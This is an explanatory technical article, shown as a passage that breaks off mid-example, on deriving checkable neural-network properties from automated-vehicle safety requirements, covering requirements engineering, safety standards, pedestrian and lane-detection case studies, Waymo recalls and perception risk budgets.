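# Deriving Neural Network Properties from System Safety Requirements

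## What it means to specify a learned component

Automated cars and aircraft use neural networks, mostly to turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into estimates of what is around them. The safety requirements for these vehicles are about what happens in the world, such as a car avoiding pedestrians or an aircraft staying on the runway. To prove something about the network itself, engineers use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a trained network and a mathematical statement about its inputs and outputs, and returns either a proof or an input for which the statement fails. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) calls this yes-or-no answer a Boolean guarantee. When a proof is not achievable, the survey allows a statistical guarantee, which comes with a bound on the error.

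A verifier cannot check a network against the requirement "avoid pedestrians" as written. The network's inputs are only arrays of numbers, and a network that detects objects in images does not steer or brake. The engineer therefore needs to give the verifier a property of the network whose proof would have some bearing on whether the car hits anyone.

A *system-level requirement* is a statement about what the whole vehicle may do in the world. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing just before and after it. A *network-level property* is a checkable statement about the network alone. The problem is to derive network-level properties from a system-level requirement while preserving the protection it gives the pedestrian.

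### From the camera to the brakes

In a typical automated car, a camera captures many images a second. A perception network marks the objects in each image, usually with boxes labeled "pedestrian" or "car", for example. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, so the car can estimate each object's speed and keep track of an object that the network misses in one image. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

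The movement changes what the camera captures next, so the chain is a *closed loop*. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, uses automatic emergency braking as its example of such a loop. Because of the loop, the harm done by a *misperception* (an output that differs from the *ground truth*, the answer perception should have given) depends on what happens next. If perception misses a pedestrian in one image, the tracker may fill the gap. A small error in position may do no harm on a straight road but a lot of harm if it moves the car towards a kerb where someone is standing.

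### The world and the machine

Requirements engineers had met this gap long before anyone put neural networks in cars. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate three kinds of statement. The requirement $R$ describes how the world ought to be once the machine is running. The environment properties $E$ describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The specification $S$ describes what the machine does at its interface with the world. A specification is good enough when

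$$E, S \vdash R,$$

that is, when the requirement follows from the environment properties and the specification taken together.

Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, but the control software cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. Two facts about the turnstile let the software meet the requirement anyway: each entry follows a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The software therefore only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins, by locking the barrier in time. Hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next, so the software has just under 760 milliseconds to lock. This deadline comes from a physical property of the turnstile and is not part of the zoo's requirement.

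Jackson and Zave also give three rules a requirement must meet to count as a specification. It may mention only things the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only things the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. "Avoid pedestrians" breaks all three rules as a specification for a perception network. It mentions pedestrians, but the network shares only pixels with the world. It constrains the car's braking, but the network controls only its own output. It also depends on the future, because a collision would happen after the network processes the image that could have helped prevent it.

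For a pedestrian detector the terms come out roughly as follows:

- $R$: the car does not hit a pedestrian.
- $E$: how pedestrians move, how well the tyres grip, how a person in the road turns into pixels, and also what the tracker, planner and controller do. Seen from the network, the rest of the car is part of the environment.
- $S$: which outputs the network gives for which pixel arrays.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the car drives at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and needs half a second from when an image is exposed to reach full braking. It then covers $14 \times 0.5 = 7$ metres before it brakes and $14^2/(2 \times 7) = 14$ metres while braking, for a total of 21 metres. Suppose also that the controller brakes on a single detection and keeps braking until the car stops. For a pedestrian standing still in the lane, it is then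 sufficient to specify that whenever the pedestrian is between 21 and 30 metres ahead, the network reports a pedestrian there.

This requirement is stricter than safety demands. At ten images a second, the car takes at least six images between 30 and 21 metres, and a detection in any one of them would be enough. The turnstile software must also follow a stricter rule than the zoo's own, and Jackson and Zave regard that strengthening as inevitable. For the car, the stricter rule is more a matter of convenience, since a rule about single images is easier to check than a rule about sequences.

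All of this rests on $E$ being true. *From Worlds to Machines*, requirements researcher van Lamsweerde's review of Michael Jackson's work, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde writes that the braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a flooded runway, a plane can slide on wheels that hardly turn, so the software can meet its specification while the requirement still fails. Likewise, if a wet road halves the car's grip, its braking distance rises from 14 to 28 metres, and a network that detects every pedestrian at 21 metres detects them 14 metres too late.

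### What a verifier can check

The usual network-level property has the form

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y,$$

where $f$ is the function the network computes, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. Seshia and colleagues give a slightly more general version in their survey, $\forall x, y:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x,y)$, in which $y$ is the network's output and the acceptable outputs may vary with the input. For the braking example $X$ would be the set of all images with a pedestrian in the lane 21 to 30 metres ahead, and $Y$ the set of outputs with a suitable box at the right place. (Strictly one needs a pair of sets for each position of the pedestrian.)

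The statistical counterpart replaces "for all" with a rate:

$$\Pr_{(x,w) \sim D}\left[f(x) \notin Y(w)\right] < p.$$

Here $D$ is a stated joint distribution over images $x$ and the true situations $w$ they depict, $Y(w)$ is the set of outputs acceptable in situation $w$, and $p$ is the permitted error rate. This form suits learned components better, because nobody expects a detector to be right on every image. It is harder to use in Jackson and Zave's argument, because a specification that holds only most of the time does not guarantee that the requirement always holds. Van Lamsweerde remarks that satisfaction arguments get much more complicated when requirements are probabilistic, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

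Verifiers have had success with "for all" properties of networks whose inputs are physical quantities, such as aircraft collision-avoidance networks that receive the position of an intruding aircraft. An engineer can define a set of positions with a few inequalities, but it is hard to define the set of images that a "for all" property should cover.

### Why images resist both halves

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, take the requirement not to run over pedestrians and split it in two: the car detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all the pedestrians it has detected. They then try to write the whole requirement, detection and avoidance together, as a property of a network $f$ that turns an image into a driving action, and end up with

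$$\forall x \in\, ?,\quad \Phi?(f(x)).$$

Both question marks are in the original. The one under "for all" stands for the set of images. Every array of colour values between 0 and 255 is technically an image, but very few such arrays look like anything, and no formula defines the ones that a camera could produce on a road, let alone the ones that show a pedestrian. Pedestrians vary in shape and clothing, and the camera may see them from any angle, in fog or in low sun.

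The question mark on $\Phi$ stands for the condition on the output. To state that the car detects and avoids all the pedestrians in $x$, or merely that a network detects them, one needs to know how many there are and where, and $x$ does not come with that information. Anyone who had an exact formula for extracting it from the pixels could install the formula in the car and would not need a network to find pedestrians. This is therefore a problem of principle that a faster verifier would not solve.

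The statistical form has the same problem. It needs a distribution $D$ over real driving, which nobody can write down, though engineers can sample from it by driving around. It also needs the true situation $w$ for each sample, which in practice comes from people who draw boxes on the images. The statistical form therefore replaces two missing formulas with labeled data, and leaves open whether the data resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

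Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose stating the property over the parameters of a driving simulator instead. The simulator $g$ turns a list of parameters $s$, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, into an image $g(s)$. The property becomes $\forall s:\; \Phi(s, f(g(s)))$, which removes both question marks. However, it covers only simulated pedestrians, so someone still has to argue that real ones look enough like them.

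### Robustness, and what it leaves out

One property of image networks is easy to state. A network is locally robust at an image $x_0$ if small changes to the pixels leave the output alone:

$$\forall \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon:\; f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0).$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ sets the limit. This property can be stated without defining a pedestrian, which largely explains why so much verification research has dealt with it. Huang and colleagues treat robustness as an important low-level requirement for certification.

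Local robustness can be stated without knowing what a pedestrian is, so it cannot have come from a requirement about pedestrians. A network that answers "road clear" to every image is perfectly robust for every $\varepsilon$. If a network misses the pedestrian in $x_0$, local robustness at $x_0$ guarantees that it also misses the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images. A network may also fail the test because a little noise makes it classify a lamp post as a tree, which is irrelevant to safety. Seshia and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that misclassifications are not equally important and that the analysis has to consider what the system is for. The requirement does not supply a value for $\varepsilon$ either. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) list computing how much robustness the safety of the whole system demands among the open challenges.

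Robustness is best seen as one entry in a *partial specification*, a list of conditions that any good detector should meet but that may not be sufficient. Another condition is that the answer to "is there a car in this image?" should not change when the car moves a little to the left. In a sequence of images, the estimated traffic should also obey the laws of physics, so a truck should not jump sideways by ten metres in a tenth of a second. Violating a condition points to a fault in the network, but meeting them all does not show that the system requirement holds. Nor does a violation always mean that the car is unsafe. In the braking example, the network could miss the pedestrian in five images out of six, violating almost any consistency condition, and the car would still stop.

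### Specifying the car instead

Many researchers conclude that perception has no full specification and never will. Daniel Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they have no short, explicit statement of which output belongs to which input. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for such components extremely difficult, if not impossible. In a talk on requirements for AI, Berry (2021) concludes that if the task is to do what humans do, whether the component meets its specification is an empirical question, answered by measuring how often it agrees with a set of human answers.

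The argument is convincing, but it shows less than it seems to. It rules out defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. It does not rule out stating exactly how far perception may stray from the truth, for instance that the estimated distance to a pedestrian within 30 metres must be right to within half a metre. Engineers can derive that requirement from braking distances and argue about it without a formula for images. They have to deal with pixels only when they check whether the component meets it.

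Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, build on roughly this opening. Since specifying the learned component is so hard, they suggest specifying the entire system, or at least a part of it large enough to have a precise specification. Keeping a minimum distance from other objects is then straightforward to express. In the later survey it becomes a formula of *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how signals unfold over time:

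$$G\,[\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow dist(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta].$$

$G$ means "at all times", $x_{AV}$ and $x_{env}$ are the positions of the automated vehicle and of an object near it, and $\Delta$ is the minimum distance. The formula has no term for a camera or a network.

"Straightforward" is a slight overstatement, because the car violates the literal formula whenever it creeps forward in a queue and a pedestrian walks up to it from behind. A usable version needs assumptions about how others behave, which brings back $E$. Seshia and colleagues accept this, and propose that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the requirement and that the car can monitor as it drives, so that it detects when they stop holding, as a monitor on the A320 would have had to detect the water.

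The remaining step is from the system to the component. For testing the network, the 2016 paper uses a "likely specification", which engineers infer from observed behaviour and which need not be exact. The 2018 survey reports earlier work that derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level specification, and adds that these constraints show where to search for failures but do not amount to a specification of the network. Rueß and Burton sketch a more ambitious approach, which is to compute which inputs to the controller lead to safe behaviour and require perception to deliver only those. They concede in a footnote that the two sides of their formula are in different languages, with states of the environment going in and the car's internal model of its surroundings coming out. This is the pedestrian-to-pixel gap again, moved to a place where an engineer can at least do some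 calculation on one side of it.

### What a derivation has to settle

A network-level property must be more specific than "avoid pedestrians". It must state which errors matter. In the braking example, missing a pedestrian in the lane clearly matters, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist probably does not, and detecting a pedestrian who isn't there matters a great deal to the driver behind, because the car may brake suddenly. The property must also state how large an error is acceptable. If the network places a pedestrian half a metre too far away, the car loses half a metre of the distance it has to stop in.

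A single error rate doesn't distinguish how often an error may occur from how long it may last. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, it misses the same person six times in a row in about one encounter in a million. If it misses the person because they are wearing a dark coat at dusk, the sixth image is as hard as the first, and six misses in a row could happen in close to one encounter in ten, even though the error rate on single images is the same.

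The answers also depend on the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic for which the system is intended. The 21 metres in the example applies only to one speed on a dry road. Each of these quantities also measures error relative to a ground truth, which somebody has to choose. It is usually a human label and sometimes a measurement from a more accurate sensor. If the people who drew the bounding boxes missed a child half hidden behind a parked van, a network that agrees with them on every image will miss the child too.

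## From a hazard to a requirement on the network

Safety engineers decide which errors matter by working backwards from harm. They start with a *hazard*, which is vehicle behaviour that can lead to harm, such as driving onto a crossing while someone is on it. They turn the hazard into a safety goal for the whole vehicle and allocate parts of that goal to subsystems. In this example, perception must report the person, the planner must decide to stop, and the brakes must work. The engineers then turn perception's part into a requirement on a component, such as the detector with its pre-processing, and finally into a requirement on the trained model, stated in terms that a machine-learning engineer can measure.

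Several methods and standards cover parts of this process. They give detailed procedures for the early steps but very little guidance on the last one, so engineers rely largely on judgement for that step.

### Finding and rating hazards

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety (second edition 2018), requires a *hazard analysis and risk assessment*. Engineers combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. A driverless car's failure to brake at a city crossing gets the worst rating on every scale, because the injuries can be fatal, crossings are common, and nobody is at the wheel. The failure is therefore assigned level D, which requires the most rigorous development but doesn't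 specify a detection distance or error rate for a camera.

ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or software that violates its specification. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has usually not malfunctioned in this sense, because the hardware works and the program runs as written.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better at finding such cases because it starts from commands instead of broken parts. Engineers draw the control loop and ask how each command could be unsafe. A command might be missing when the car needs it, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or short. For example, the planner might not brake while someone is crossing. The engineers then look for scenarios that lead there. The tracker might have deleted a pedestrian whom the detector had missed for half a second.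 This scenario suggests a property the network should have (no long runs of misses), but STPA has no procedure for calculating the longest run that is safe.

### Standards for systems that work as designed

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the harm that a fault-free system can do. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain the standard's model of cause and effect with a stop sign of an unfamiliar design. The sign is a *triggering condition* because it activates a weakness in the network, whose training data contained nothing similar. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the error does not cause hazardous behaviour. The model helps engineers separate harmful errors from harmless ones, but it does not give them a permitted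 error rate. Gauerhof's doctoral thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly states how to ensure the safety of machine-learned functions.

ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It sets out a safety lifecycle for the AI system, from refining the requirements to assembling an assurance argument. The British Standards Institution's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies parts of it to an object detector. Developers who follow the specification still have to choose the metrics and limits for their own network.

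The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) comes closest to covering the last step. Its six stages run from scoping and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and each stage yields evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A companion process called SACE does the same for the whole system and supplies the component requirements that AMLAS starts from. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) conclude that neither process gives detailed guidance on how to write or judge machine-learning safety requirements. Hawkins is also the first author of AMLAS, so this criticism comes from one of its own developers.

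Aviation has further to go. Its software standard, DO-178C, relies on tracing code back to requirements, and nobody can trace an individual weight in a network to a requirement. In 2019 the engineering society SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee, G-34/WG-114, which had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy by the end of 2024. Its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft when the committee invited comments through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the US aviation regulator, gives a target publication date of June 2026, while the group's page at EUROCAE gives 31 December 2026. The draft sets out a process for development and certification, so applicants would still have to derive the properties of their particular network.

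### A pedestrian at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, follow the route for one requirement: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." Ego is the automated car. It drives in daylight on UK roads in variable weather, with a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. To keep the case simple, people cross only at the crossing. From this the team derives three performance requirements for the detector:

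- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it, where "close" means within one metre.
- In a sequence of images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The detector must also meet these requirements throughout the operational design domain and despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens.

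The reasons behind the numbers vary in strength. The one-in-five limit is based on the design of the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50-centimetre figure is based on an assessment, without a calculation, that it leaves enough margin. The 50-metre figure is based on comfortable braking, in which a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h each second and stops in three seconds. But the car would travel only 25 metres while braking, and 50 metres is how far it would go in three seconds without slowing down. The remaining 25 metres could allow for 1.5 seconds of reaction time, though Gauerhof and colleagues don't present them that way.

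The one-metre rule can identify a person as about to cross too late for the car to stop. Suppose a person is four metres from the crossing and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second when the car is 50 metres away. The person comes within one metre of the crossing about two seconds later. If the car has kept its speed, it is then 14 metres away and can no longer stop in time. Gauerhof and colleagues call it conservative to treat everyone close to the crossing as about to cross, but they also assume that nobody further away will cross before the car arrives, which is not conservative.

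### What a detection range leaves open

The earlier braking example counted only the delay and the braking distance. A fuller calculation also includes the distance driven while the system confirms a detection, and the position error:

$$d = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + v\,t_{\text{confirm}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_{\text{delay}}$ the time until the brakes take hold, $t_{\text{confirm}}$ the time the system takes to confirm a detection, $a$ the deceleration and $e$ the position error. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with half a second for each delay, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a position error of half a metre, this gives $6.9 + 6.9 + 16.1 + 0.5$, or about 30.5 metres.

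"Detect pedestrians at 30.5 metres" sounds like a specification, but it leaves most of the content undefined:

- **Who counts as a pedestrian.** The number does not settle whether the detector must report somebody on an electric scooter, or a person of whom only the head is visible above a parked car.
- **How far to the side perception must look.** The car needs 3.3 seconds to stop, and a walker covers 4.6 metres in that time.
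- **What confirmation requires.** Half a second contains 15 images at 30 a second. The tracker might need a detection in three of them or in all 15.
- **Where the distance starts.** A camera behind the windscreen may be two metres behind the front bumper.
- **Which roads it applies to.** With half the grip, as on the wet road in the earlier example, the range grows to 46.5 metres.
- **How often perception may fail**, and how many false alarms it may raise in exchange for fewer misses.
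- **What happens when someone appears later.** No detector can report a person at 30 metres who steps out from behind a van at 15. The planner has to deal with this by driving more slowly past parked vans.

Gauerhof and colleagues fill some of these gaps with requirements on the data. The images must show the kinds of crossings and pedestrians found in the UK, taken from roughly the same position as the car's camera. They must include enough variation in weather, people, distance and occlusion. Every pedestrian must be correctly labelled, with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10 per cent too large in either dimension.

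The team then checked JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars, against the list. JAAD has no UK locations, no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. Most of its pedestrians are very close to the car, so it hardly covers the 50 metres at which the detector has to work. An engineer who looked only at average accuracy on JAAD would have missed these gaps, which is a good reason to write such requirements down.

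The team's trained detector also did poorly. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29 per cent for people taller than 50 pixels and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These figures don't measure performance against the one-in-five limit, which concerns the same person over successive frames, and the team had no pipeline for measuring that.

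There is also a mismatch between metres and pixels. For example, a hypothetical camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, would show a 1.7-metre-tall person 50 metres away as 34 pixels tall, too small to count in either miss rate. A label that is 10 per cent too tall can extend 3.4 pixels below the person's feet. An engineer who computes the distance from the bottom of that box gets 44 metres. The label satisfies the data requirement, but the computed distance is wrong by almost six metres, about twelve times the permitted 50 centimetres. A stereo camera can measure distance separately, but the 50-centimetre limit then applies to that measurement as well as to the network.

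### Keeping a car in its lane

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives numerical requirements for a neural network from a car's safety requirements. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A network detects the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

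| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error may stay above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; permitted failure probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolates from old lane markings for at most 0.94 s |
| Lane detector | Goes fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
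| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared error of detected markings below 0.66 m |

*Recall* is the share of real markings that the model finds, *precision* is the share of its reported markings that are real, and *accuracy* is the share of all its outputs that are correct. The 94 frames and the 0.94 seconds imply a camera that takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, the permitted 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

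The 0.66 metres comes from a calculation of the safe drivable area. The 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ is perception's share of the hourly failure probability, which the team allocates using published failure rates of components. The team also adds a 30-centimetre limit, to be refined by testing, against mistaking debris or scraps of worn paint for markings.

These probabilities do not cover some failures. If the network always fails on a particular kind of image, its failure probability is 1 for as long as it keeps receiving such images. Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to eliminate these failures before release. If developers find any reproducible failure during validation, their earlier assumptions are invalid and they must go back through the safety process.

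### Checking the arithmetic

The team limits the share of frames without a detection to 0.798. This number is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the target it sets for a run of failures:

$$0.798^{94} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the frames are independent, but successive images of the same worn paint are nearly identical. Under this limit alone, the detector could output nothing in four out of five frames.

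Even if frames are independent, the number is not enough to meet the hourly target. The formula gives the chance that one stretch of 94 frames contains no detection, but an hour contains 360,000 frames in which such a stretch can begin. The expected number of such stretches is $360{,}000 \times 0.202 \times 6 \times 10^{-10}$, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is more than 4,000 times the failure probability allowed for the whole car.

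For wrong detections, the team does try to account for dependence. It assumes that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, requires the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and arrives at an initial error rate $p$ of at most 0.027. The paper does not print the formula, but this one reproduces the result:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p \cdot 1.05^{\,i} = p^{143} \cdot 1.05^{10153} < 6 \times 10^{-10}.$$

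If this is the formula, some of its factors cannot be probabilities. With $p = 0.027$, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, and the last one is about 28. Capping them at 1 would relax the limit to about 0.24, so the error happens to make the requirement stricter. The limit also depends heavily on the growth factor, for which the paper cites no measurements. It is 0.053 with a growth factor of 1.04, and 0.014 with 1.06.

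An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the final requirement is only 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the calculated figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they do not quantify either. Putting an error rate of 0.111 back into the formula gives a value above 10⁷⁸, which cannot be a probability. The threshold may be reasonable, since other parts of the car catch errors, but it is a judgement and does not follow from the 10⁻⁸.

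The other model requirements don't restore the stricter limit. On a highway where nearly every frame shows a marking, a detector that only just meets the recall and precision thresholds is wrong about 9.4 per cent of the time, more than three times the 0.027 limit. The position requirement has a units problem, because mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, the typical error can reach 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that perception may not exceed for long.

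The case study is still more useful than a bare list of thresholds because it includes a reason for each number, which lets a reader find the weak steps.

### Covering the operating conditions piece by piece

These thresholds apply to one set of conditions. To extend them, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into *partial operational domains*, each describing a specific operating scenario. They arrange the domain's attributes, which cover scenery, weather and moving objects, in a tree. Starting from a base domain, such as a highway in sunshine, they change an attribute that affects the network, such as sun to rain, and attach a set of model requirements to the resulting domain. They merge the partial domains until the result covers every condition relevant to the network. Robustness then means meeting the performance requirements in each partial domain, not only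 on average.

Experts decide which attributes matter. Road surface quality belongs in the tree because it affects lane detection, but air temperature may not need to be included. The engineers record the attributes they leave out so that someone can revisit the decision.

This keeps the work manageable only if engineers leave out many combinations. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, but changing one attribute at a time from the base domain gives only 21 partial domains. These would miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions coincide, as might happen with low sun and a wet road. The tree also contains only attributes that somebody has thought of. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. Their example is the electric scooter, which the makers of many datasets did not foresee and which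 a detector would generally classify as a pedestrian. If the planner then uses walking speed, it will predict the rider's position incorrectly.

### Hazards missing from the list

The derivation can protect people only from hazards that engineers have listed. ISO 21448 accepts that some scenarios will remain unknown. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field for new risks.

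Recent recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show what such monitoring finds. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car's perception had worked, but it had no rule that made it stop for such water on faster roads, and a better detection rate would not have supplied one. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The filing does not mention whether the company's hazard analysis had included floods on fast roads, but the car evidently did not handle them adequately.

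A listed hazard can still occur when two requirements conflict. Waymo's cars were designed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, and also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Each rule is sensible by itself, and both were in the software before August 2025, when the company changed how it predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring and updated the fleet that November. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

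Freeway construction zones combined both kinds of failure. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the failure to recognise the zone could have become a requirement on a perception network. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. It had responded to the flood in the same way, by excluding places and weather with a raised risk of flooding.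 Shrinking the operational design domain protects people before anyone has worked out the missing requirement, provided the company can predict where the hazard will occur.

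## Dividing a permitted crash rate among perception errors

In the lane-keeping case study, perception received a permitted failure probability per hour, but the model's accuracy threshold did not follow from it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to close this gap with a *risk budget*. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts from a permitted probability that perception errors cause a crash. It divides this probability among scenarios, viewing conditions and types of error, until each share is a limit on something an engineer can count in a test set. Each step uses a rule of probability, so an engineer can also work in the other direction, from a detector's measured error rates to an upper bound on the crashes it will cause.

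### Scenarios and sequences of errors

The basic unit of ISCaP is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which pairs a driving scenario with a set of error sequences. In the scenario, a particular action by the car would lead to a crash. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches, starting the turn would lead to a crash. The set contains every sequence of errors that would make the car take that action, such as missing the oncoming car in enough successive frames that the planner starts the turn. (A frame is one sensor reading and the component's output for it.) The set excludes errors that would not lead to the action, such as missing a car parked far behind.

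If the patterns do not overlap, their crash probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i \gamma_i.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the share of the budget for pattern $i$, and $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ is a reserve for crashes that fit no pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the reserve on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 per cent. They note that this assumes crash data from human drivers apply to automated cars. The assumption is doubtful, because few human drivers would treat a flooded road the way Waymo's software did.

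The template then splits each pattern's crash probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}, M_i, S_i) = P(\text{crash} \mid M_i, S_i) \times P(M_i \mid S_i) \times P(S_i).$$

$S_i$ means that the car is in the scenario, and $M_i$ means that one of the hazardous error sequences occurs in it. The last factor is the *exposure*, which engineers estimate from driving data. They can estimate the first factor by injecting errors into a simulator, or conservatively set it to 1. Only the middle factor directly measures how well the detector works. The engineers must also show that $M_i$ covers every perception error that can cause a crash in this scenario.

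### From sequences to single frames

A good detector rarely produces a whole hazardous sequence, so engineers would need an enormous amount of driving to measure $P(M_i \mid S_i)$ directly. ISCaP therefore splits it again by *perception-only conditions*. These are circumstances, such as lighting or the colour of the other car, that affect how often perception fails but do not constrain how the car drives:

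$$P(M_i \mid S_i) = \sum_j P(M_i \mid S_i, C_j)\, P(C_j \mid S_i).$$

Weather services can supply the frequency of rain, and sales statistics the frequency of black cars. These frequencies may depend on the scenario, since rain is more likely when the road is slippery. Engineers can choose the conditions by systematically studying what disturbs a camera or lidar. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) instead learn the conditions from data. They group images by properties such as weather, time of day and contrast, and compute the share of misperceptions in each group.

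The last step connects the sequence to single frames. For each scenario and condition, the engineer collects $N$ test frames and computes a *risk-aware metric*:

$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \in F_i(y)\right].$$

$f(x)$ is the detector's output, $y$ is the ground truth, and $F_i(y)$ is the set of outputs that contain the relevant error. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints "not in" where this formula has "in", evidently by mistake, since its results are miss rates.) Ordinary recall counts every missed object equally, while this metric might count only misses of the car directly ahead. Another formula converts the per-frame rate into a probability for the whole sequence, and it can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues point out that rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a reflective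 car body will keep causing the same error.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full. A car drives at up to 40 km/h (11.11 m/s) in a small city, in clear summer daylight. PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, processes 10 frames a second. Another car is stopped in the lane ahead, just far enough away that braking comfortably, at 2.01 m/s², would leave a gap of 4 metres. At 40 km/h, that distance is 34.7 metres, and braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

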